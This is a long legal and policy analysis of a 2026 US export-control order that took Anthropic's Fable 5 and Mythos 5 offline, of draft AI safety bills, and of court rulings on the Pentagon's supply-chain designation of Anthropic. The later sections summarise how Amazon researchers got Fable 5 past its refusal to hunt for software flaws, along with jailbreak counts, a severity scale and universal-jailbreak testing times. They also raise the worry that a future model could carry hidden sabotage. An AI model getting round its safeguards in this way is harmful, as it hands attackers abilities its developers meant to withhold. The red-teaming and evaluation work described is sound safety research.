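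Critics also objected to the draft's effect on other authorities. It would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state law only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's framework, and the October draft seems to fall short of that.

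Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days after the leak. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his full reply. Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut a model down. He thought it was probably time to revisit the thresholds for harm. He promised only more discussion of the court procedure, and he defended having judges apply "a meaningful standard".

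He also said that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". That leaves a large gap in its protection. The draft forbids any other department to suspend a model, but Commerce, which would bring the court cases, also sends "is informed" letters. It could argue that a licence requirement for foreigners is an export control and not a suspension. The department would have a strong reason to use the letter again, because a judge would owe it no deference in court. A statute of this kind would need to bar officials from using export law to achieve the same result.

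### Whether a company should write the rules that bind it

Anthropic's opponents have long said that it promotes regulation for its own benefit, but they disagree about how it would gain. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups. On his theory, Anthropic wants heavy rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them, whereas the critics of October 2026 thought it wanted light rules for itself.

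The thresholds in the June framework partly answer Sacks's charge, since they would exempt almost every start-up, but they do less to answer the newer one. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a court-enforceable test but warns that a regulated company tends to set the bar "where the proposer can clear it". He expects the definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline numbers.

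A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what a company must report can be much too high for deciding when anyone may intervene. Cimino defended the October draft's threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do, but California uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and disclose, and asks only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", the same two adjectives Anthropic used in June. The October draft uses the figures to limit when a court may stop a model, and also requires the risk to be imminent.

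On December 7, Amodei said some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legislative language. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he had not read the text and thought his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft may owe more to lawyers protecting a client that had just lost two products for 18 days than to a plan to weaken the law. Either motive could have the same effect on Congress. Legislators need technical help from the companies they regulate, and the usual remedy for a self-interested draft is to get competing drafts from people with other interests.

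### Whether a judge can act in time

Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, thinks a hearing before the order is the wrong design for frontier AI. Some mistakes, such as permanently losing control of a system, would be impossible to undo, so he wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He says this already happens, "except in a terrible ad hoc fashion", and would prefer a formal power that the company could quickly challenge in court.

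Anthropic replies that courts already handle urgent dangers. Cimino gave occupational safety and chemical risks as examples. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labor secretary can ask a federal judge to stop work that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer, but it then lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz calls this his own plan "with a fig leaf", because the employer still gets no hearing before the order takes effect.

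The two plans largely converge, because a judge who hears only the government, late on a Friday, about a technical matter, will usually grant what it asks. But in June, going to a judge would still have required Commerce to provide a sworn statement of facts, probably from someone who understood the jailbreak. Under a five-day limit, the order would also have lapsed by Wednesday, June 17, unless the government returned to argue its case with Anthropic present.

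American surveillance law has a procedure for cases that cannot wait even a few hours. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop. The provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework works much the same way. It gives officials the speed Mowshowitz wants and requires the government to go to court, which matters most to a small developer that cannot afford to sue.

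Full litigation can also move quickly. On June 15, 1971, a federal judge temporarily stopped the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on June 30, after hearings in two lower courts. The case took 15 days, three fewer than the controls on Anthropic's models lasted. Several justices complained about the haste, even though they could read the documents in dispute. A judge deciding what a jailbreak lets a model do would need someone to run tests. Courts can appoint experts for that, but finding one with no ties to any AI company might take longer than the tests.

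### The First Amendment argument

The Pentagon Papers case was about prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts are far more hostile to such orders than to punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the censorship law because it left it to the exhibitor to challenge a ban. The Court held that the censor had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and could hold up a film only briefly before a judge ruled. If offering an AI model counts as speech, the government would owe a developer something close to the procedure in Anthropic's October draft, whether or not Congress passed it.

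The digital-rights group EFF compares the June order to the government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued with EFF's help. By the time a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing. The panel found that Commerce's rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals and denied applicants judicial review. The rules behind Lutnick's letter are much the same in these respects.

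The case is a weaker precedent than it may seem because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the larger panel could decide. The original panel had also limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read to learn from one another, and said that much software is surely not expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that courts must consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

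Anthropic published no code in June, but its customers do receive text, and the First Amendment protects people who want to receive information as well as those who want to speak. Courts have not settled whether text written by a machine counts as speech. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

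Even a judge who treated it as speech might allow a narrow order. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Working code for attacking a power grid might justify the same treatment. An order that also stopped Fable 5 from drafting contracts and explaining poems is much harder to justify. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation, but objects to controls that officials impose alone, without clear standards.

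The argument therefore does more to narrow an order than to rule one out. It also gives developers a constitutional claim they could bring even though export controls are exempt from ordinary judicial review.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the deployment of risky models and would override some state laws. It began as part of a much larger discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered energy, labour and education, according to a Cato Institute analysis of its effect on free speech. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By October, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked real systems, safety advocates were using the Act as the standard that Anthropic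 had failed to meet.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has been negotiating a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that people following the talks saw it as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a text the public had not seen. The senators were still negotiating in mid-October. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

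Cruz described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If that is its full scope, it would not have applied to the June order, which concerned hacking, or to the July break-in. Officials worried about a model's hacking abilities could still act only under export law.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency that would certify models before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

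None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending when the session ends in January will lapse.

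## How much notice is owed: the court rulings on the Pentagon's ban on Claude

Until Congress passes one of these bills, a developer's right to be heard before an order takes effect depends mainly on the Fifth Amendment. No court has yet applied it to a withdrawal order, but two courts have applied it to the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and they disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco held that the government should have heard Anthropic before excluding it. In September, the D.C. Circuit held that a prompt explanation and a chance to object afterwards were enough.

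### What a company can expect before a security order

Courts start from the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a dispute over federal disability benefits. Officials wrote to George Eldridge that they had tentatively concluded his disability had ended, gave their reasons, and invited a response. He disputed the reasons in writing, and they then stopped his payments. Eldridge argued that they owed him a hearing in person first, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would catch, and what burden the better procedure would place on the government. It reasoned that officials can usually judge a medical file on paper, and that Eldridge could have a full hearing later and collect the payments he had missed if he won.

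Eldridge lost, but the government gave him its reasons and a chance to answer them before it stopped his payments. Anthropic says it got less than that in June. The point about back pay also helps a developer's case, because Anthropic had no obvious way to recover 18 days of lost sales by winning later.

The D.C. Circuit applied the test to national security in *Ralls* (2014), a case about wind farms near a Navy site. Ralls had met with the committee that reviews foreign investments and answered its questions, but officials never told the company what worried them. The court held that Ralls did not get a real chance to respond, because it had not seen even the unclassified evidence. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that it could still review how he had reached it. That holding would matter to any company challenging an export order, because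 Congress has also exempted those orders from most judicial review.

The same court held in *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022) that the hearing can take place entirely on paper. The Federal Communications Commission had revoked the company's licences to carry calls and data in the United States because the Chinese government could exploit its network. The court rejected China Telecom's request for live testimony before a neutral judge, and relied on the unclassified evidence alone. The FCC's process still took about a year and a half. The company kept operating throughout and then had 60 days to wind down its services.

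A company facing a security order can normally expect the reasons, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing, but nothing like a trial. The government can postpone all of this in a real emergency, such as when a warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money before the government freezes it.

### From the ultimatum to the designation letters

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, with Anthropic's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance in place throughout. It had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei and his colleagues that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted "all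 lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also said he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said the decision was "final."

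On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, then completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Anthropic received a letter saying that its products presented a supply chain risk and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The designation took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal to the department. Anthropic did not see the memorandum or the other supporting papers until after it sued on March 9.

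Hegseth in fact issued two designations, under two statutes with different rules on notice.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the decision, with 30 days to respond; afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
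| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Congress passed the older law, section 3252, in response to fears of counterfeit parts and malicious code. Judge Lin presumed that it did not require a hearing because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights. The law relies on internal checks instead. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and make the written finding. He must also tell the relevant congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

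The department missed several of these steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered one. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, whose job was research and engineering, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulation.

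These checks matter more when the supplier gets no hearing. An intelligence official who had no part in the contract talks might have asked how Anthropic could sabotage a model running on the Pentagon's own systems. Michael had spent three months arguing with the company, so he was less likely to notice a weakness in his own case.

### Why Judge Lin required notice first

Judge Lin first had to identify something the Constitution protects. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but a company's reputation counts as part of its liberty if the government damages it and also takes away a legal right. Lawyers call this rule "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first.

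Judge Lin thought Anthropic's position was similar. The designation labelled the company an adversary and took away the right every other company has to be considered for federal work. The department argued that the label had done no real damage, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on March 26. Anthropic estimated that without the suspension it would lose billions of dollars in 2026.

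She then asked whether notice would have prevented a mistake, and the evidence on this was unusually clear. Michael's main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff explained in sworn statements that the company could not do this. Once the Pentagon installs a model, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or even see what users type. The department and its cloud providers test any replacement model before approving it.

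Michael repeated the claim about a mid-operation shutdown in a declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one on March 24. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the department's real worry was a future model with sabotage hidden inside it. A phone call between engineers could probably have refuted the original claim before Hegseth signed anything. The claim remained the main official justification for about three weeks, and Anthropic had to sue to learn what that justification was.

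The government might still have been allowed to skip notice if it had shown that waiting was dangerous, but Judge Lin found that it had not. The model already in use could not change, and a future one could do no harm until the Pentagon chose to install it. Secrecy did not justify withholding notice either, because the Pentagon had filed its entire record on the public docket. Elsewhere in the order, she noted that Michael emailed Anthropic on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

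The department also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Judge Lin replied that later review can replace prior notice only if there is a strong reason for the delay. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that, without a particular need for speed, the department should have warned Hesai, shown it the unclassified material and let it reply in writing.

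The judge accepted that the government could often make a designation under section 3252 without a hearing, because the supplier was foreign or the danger immediate. She did not treat Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 as notice. Anthropic learned from it what would happen and when, but could respond only by accepting the contract terms, and could not dispute a claim of sabotage that nobody had yet made.

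A harder objection is that a hearing would have changed nothing. Hegseth had called his decision final before Michael's memorandum existed. According to Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a live blog of the July 30 hearing, a government lawyer told Judge Lin that the department would probably fix any procedural oversights and reach the same decision. She wrote in her ruling that a court can excuse a missed step only if it clearly had no effect, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. That seems optimistic about Hegseth. But a written rebuttal would also have reached his advisers and the committees in Congress, and would have made it much harder for Michael to repeat the shutdown claim in court.

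### What Anthropic won, and what the government can still do

A company that proves it should have had notice may still not get the order lifted. In Hesai's case, and in earlier ones about groups designated as terrorist organisations, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it sent the designations back for the government to reconsider and left them in force in the meantime. The Pentagon asked for the same treatment, but Judge Lin refused because, besides the lack of a hearing, she had found that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition of a risk, that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott, and that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech.

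The right to notice is seriously limited because a developer could win on that point and still have its model kept offline. If a court ruled that Commerce should have shown the developer its evidence before taking the model offline, but found nothing else wrong, the judge could tell the department to hold the hearing now and leave the model offline until then. Judges weigh how serious an error is against the disruption of setting the order aside, and Commerce would argue that putting a dangerous model back online would be very disruptive. The developer would do better to challenge the evidence or the legal authority as well.

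Judge Lin set the designation aside and permanently barred the agencies that had acted on it or on Trump's post from enforcing either. As Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, she also cancelled the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic and the orders nine agencies had issued. Her relief order expressly leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or switch suppliers by lawful means. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish phasing out Claude by September 30.

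The judge refused to delay the injunction even for a week, noting that the government had been under her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pentagon's other exclusion of Claude, under a separate statute, had stayed in force the whole time. If the department was still removing Claude under that statute, suspending the exclusion she had enjoined would not have exposed it to much risk.

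### Why the D.C. Circuit accepted notice afterwards

Section 4713, which governs the other exclusion, normally gives a supplier more protection, because the agency head must consider the supplier's response before deciding. But Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic received an explanation as the exclusion took effect.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". But it agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on May 19. At the argument, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, seemed doubtful that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block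 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas and Rao formed the majority on September 25, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The D.C. Circuit held that the department satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The majority also saw the facts very differently from Judge Lin. Anthropic trains its values into Claude, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing overseas operation. The majority thought this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

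Judge Lin had considered the same incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. The refusals she examined involved a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

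The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers sabotage by an adversary, while section 4713 covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. A supplier that openly builds in restrictions fits section 4713's broader wording more easily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of this reading when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

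On notice, though, the facts were the same, and the claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's actions. It gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth insisted that Anthropic keep supplying the model for up to six months. A 30-day notice period would have fit easily within that time. The best counterargument is that the exclusion also immediately stopped new contracts and new uses of Claude, which might matter during a war. Even so, Anthropic could have answered a written notice in a few days while the department held off on new contracts.

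The later hearing was slow too. Anthropic received the letter on March 4 and told the court on June 4 that it had the department's decision on reconsideration. The court had agreed to speed up the case, but it ruled nearly seven months after the exclusion began.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Full courts seldom grant such requests. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one is likely to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November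 20.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. Other agencies may buy Claude.

### What carries over to a withdrawal order

A developer fighting a withdrawal order would want to rely on Judge Lin's ruling, but a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges. The D.C. Circuit's decisions bind the federal district court in Washington, where Legion LegalTech filed its suit over the June order. A developer based in San Francisco could sue there instead, as Anthropic did over section 3252.

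Anthropic would also have to show that the government had taken something the Constitution protects. The interest that Judge Lin recognised would be a poor fit, because Lutnick's letter of June 12 warned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models but did not call Anthropic an adversary or make it ineligible for federal contracts. A claim to property, such as the company's contracts with paying customers, would be more natural. Anthropic also made a property claim against the Pentagon, but Judge Lin did not need to decide it.

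The government would answer that an export licence requirement doesn't take away anything a company owns. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is good for a user in Toronto, but weaker for a Canadian engineer in Seattle, whose subscription counts as foreign trade only under export law. It is weakest for American customers. Commerce would say that the letter did not restrict sales to Americans and that Anthropic chose to stop them. A judge who looked at what the company could actually do at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday would probably conclude that it had no real choice.

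Customers have a much weaker claim to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home it considered substandard, so the residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to be heard, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital or software company that depends on Claude is in much the same position. Such customers will have a say before a cut-off only if Congress or the agency gives them one.

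Section 3252 requires neither notice nor a hearing, but Judge Lin held that the Constitution could still require a hearing. The same reasoning applies to an "is informed" letter, which also needs no prior notice under the export statute. Her findings about missed steps are much less useful for challenging export controls. She could enforce the rules on less intrusive measures and risk assessments under the Administrative Procedure Act, a route that is largely closed for export controls.

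Her finding on urgency does not apply to the Commerce controls. The Pentagon decided when to install a new version of Claude, so it could wait safely. Commerce had no such control over Fable 5, which anyone with a subscription could use on the afternoon of June 12. If officials honestly believed that a jailbreak had unlocked the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, they had a much better reason than Hegseth did to act before giving notice. A court would still ask why the controls had to cover Mythos 5 too, since it had no cybersecurity safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. Commerce might cite the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, but Lutnick's letter did not mention that.

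The D.C. Circuit's reasons for deference do not fit the June order well either. The court was reluctant to tell the military which software to use in a war, but the June order decided what everyone else could use. In April the court was weighing harm to one company's finances, whereas the June order also cut off hospitals, software firms and security researchers who were not involved in any dispute.

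The June order has a problem even under the D.C. Circuit's approach. The majority upheld the Pentagon's exclusion because Anthropic promptly got the reasons and then a fair opportunity to contest them. Lutnick's letter gave no details and offered no way to object except by applying for a licence. The government could argue that the talks in Washington, which began within two days, served the same purpose, and a judge might agree, since due process does not require a particular form. But *Ralls* suggests that meetings count for little unless the company knows what it has to answer, and the government described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally. Commerce could have met much of this objection on June 12 by attaching Amazon's report and naming an official to receive a written reply. The report was a private company's research, and no one has said it contained government secrets.

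A challenge to a withdrawal order should move faster than the Pentagon case did. A supplier that can still sell to other customers can tolerate a three-month wait. But competitors may overtake a withdrawn frontier model in that time, so a developer that wins its case could get back a product worth much less than when it was withdrawn.

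## What evidence should justify a cut-off

If Commerce had attached Amazon's report to its June 12 letter, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to answer. That would not have settled whether the report was good enough to justify taking two models offline. The regulation Lutnick cited required officials to find an "unacceptable risk", but it does not specify how they should measure the risk or how sure they must be.

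### What Amazon found, and who saw it

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. According to her account in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software with security flaws, some already public and others that the researchers had planted in newly written code. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for the flaws. The researchers found a way around the refusal, but they had to take several further steps by hand to turn the model's answers into working test scripts. They ran the same tests on Mythos and an Opus model.

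Anthropic said on June 12 that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and previously known. That description does not fully fit the planted flaws, because no model could have read about them in its training data. They are a better test of whether a model can find new flaws, though they may also be easy to find.

The finding reached senior officials at least partly by word of mouth. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. The government acted only against Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. It is unclear whether Trump, Bessent or Lutnick had read Amazon's report or had only heard it described.

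### A serious exposure or a minor bypass

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They had good reason to fear the abilities behind those safeguards. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the director of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, presumably in a test. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the "test ranges" that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Neither report shows that Amazon's technique gave anyone access to those abilities.

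Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. The security professionals who signed the June 14 letter went further and wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

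Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about Amazon's examples, but it does not show what the same technique would have produced on harder ones. A better test would use the technique on Fable 5 to look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 cannot. If Fable 5 found them, the officials were right to be alarmed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor the government has described a test like this.

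There is little independent evidence about Fable 5. The commercial testing firm 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on the model before the shutdown cut its testing short, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5's safeguards could evidently be bypassed, though by far fewer of these jailbreaks than Opus 4.7's, and the count does not show what each jailbreak unlocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several other organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

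The most useful opinion would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order. But this is Anthropic's summary, and outsiders have little chance of checking it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

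Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Five things that officials might have to prove

Much of the argument in June was about whether anyone had really jailbroken Fable 5. Even a clear answer would have settled very little, because the case for withdrawing a model depends on at least five claims:

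- someone can get past the model's safeguards
- doing so gives an attacker a real added ability
- other available models do not offer the same ability
- serious harm is likely, and likely soon
- no milder measure would deal with the danger

Each part of the case for a cut-off needs its own evidence. A researcher with an ordinary account can demonstrate a bypass of the model's safeguards, but judging how much the bypass helps attackers requires knowing what tools they already have. Whether harm is likely soon depends on who is trying to use the model, which intelligence analysts are more likely to know than engineers. The developer usually knows most about milder measures, since it runs the safeguards and can see the accounts and logs.

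After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it takes to use, and the more easily others could find it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack rates 4, while help with a simple attack found in common tutorials rates 0. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 no matter how easy it is to use.

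Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would rate 0. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, it would rate near the top, because it was simple and the press had described it within days. The dispute over severity therefore depends entirely on how much ability the technique added, and the government has published nothing about that.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes its severity rating depend on what is already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today would rate 0, since any scanner can find it. Similarly, one careless release makes every later jailbreak look less serious, and each developer can defend its model by pointing to the previous one. Officials could reduce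 this problem by assessing equally capable American models together. They can do much less about a Chinese model that anyone can download, and once such a model has the same abilities, withdrawing the American one mostly hurts defenders.

### Why perfect resistance to jailbreaks cannot be the test

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials wanted safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. No developer can offer that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from its tests of frontier systems since November 2023. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly. Before Fable 5 went on sale, testers playing the attacker spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found a handful of jailbreaks, SC Media reported. If any bypass justified a cut-off, officials could have ordered one against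 Anthropic and all its competitors on the day Fable 5 launched.

AI Village is a group that has run public events for breaking AI safeguards. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that governments may regulate AI, but says a standard of perfect resistance to such attempts would be "impossible to apply consistently across frontier models". The standard would also be unfair, because when every company breaks a rule, officials can choose which one to punish. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might simply come down to an "attitude fix".

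Even if no model can meet a perfect standard, a more capable model could still have to meet a stricter one, because a bypass that would be a nuisance in a weak model could be disastrous in a strong one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, points out that Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards.

Testers can already roughly measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how long they take to find a universal one. The UK institute reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours for its testers over successive models. Officials could require a model with Mythos-level hacking abilities to withstand, say, several hundred hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak, and require much less of a weaker model. Fable 5 would probably have passed, although the UK institute's early progress towards a universal jailbreak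 would have been a reason to keep testing. Under this standard, a narrow bypass would count against a model only if it produced something that weaker models could not.

### What the House members asked

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 raised most of these points. In 12 questions, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, they asked about the technical evaluations, the comparison with other models, and the factual basis for his finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had taken part, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the concern. They requested a response by June 26 and said they would welcome a classified roundtable if necessary, so secrecy alone did not justify leaving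 their questions unanswered.

No written reply appears to be public. The closest thing to one is the mid-July testimony of Kessler, the export-control chief, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global. He said officials had acted on their assessment of the danger of letting the model spread. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. His answer leaves open whether CAISI, which was able to evaluate the model, had done so before Lutnick signed the letter.

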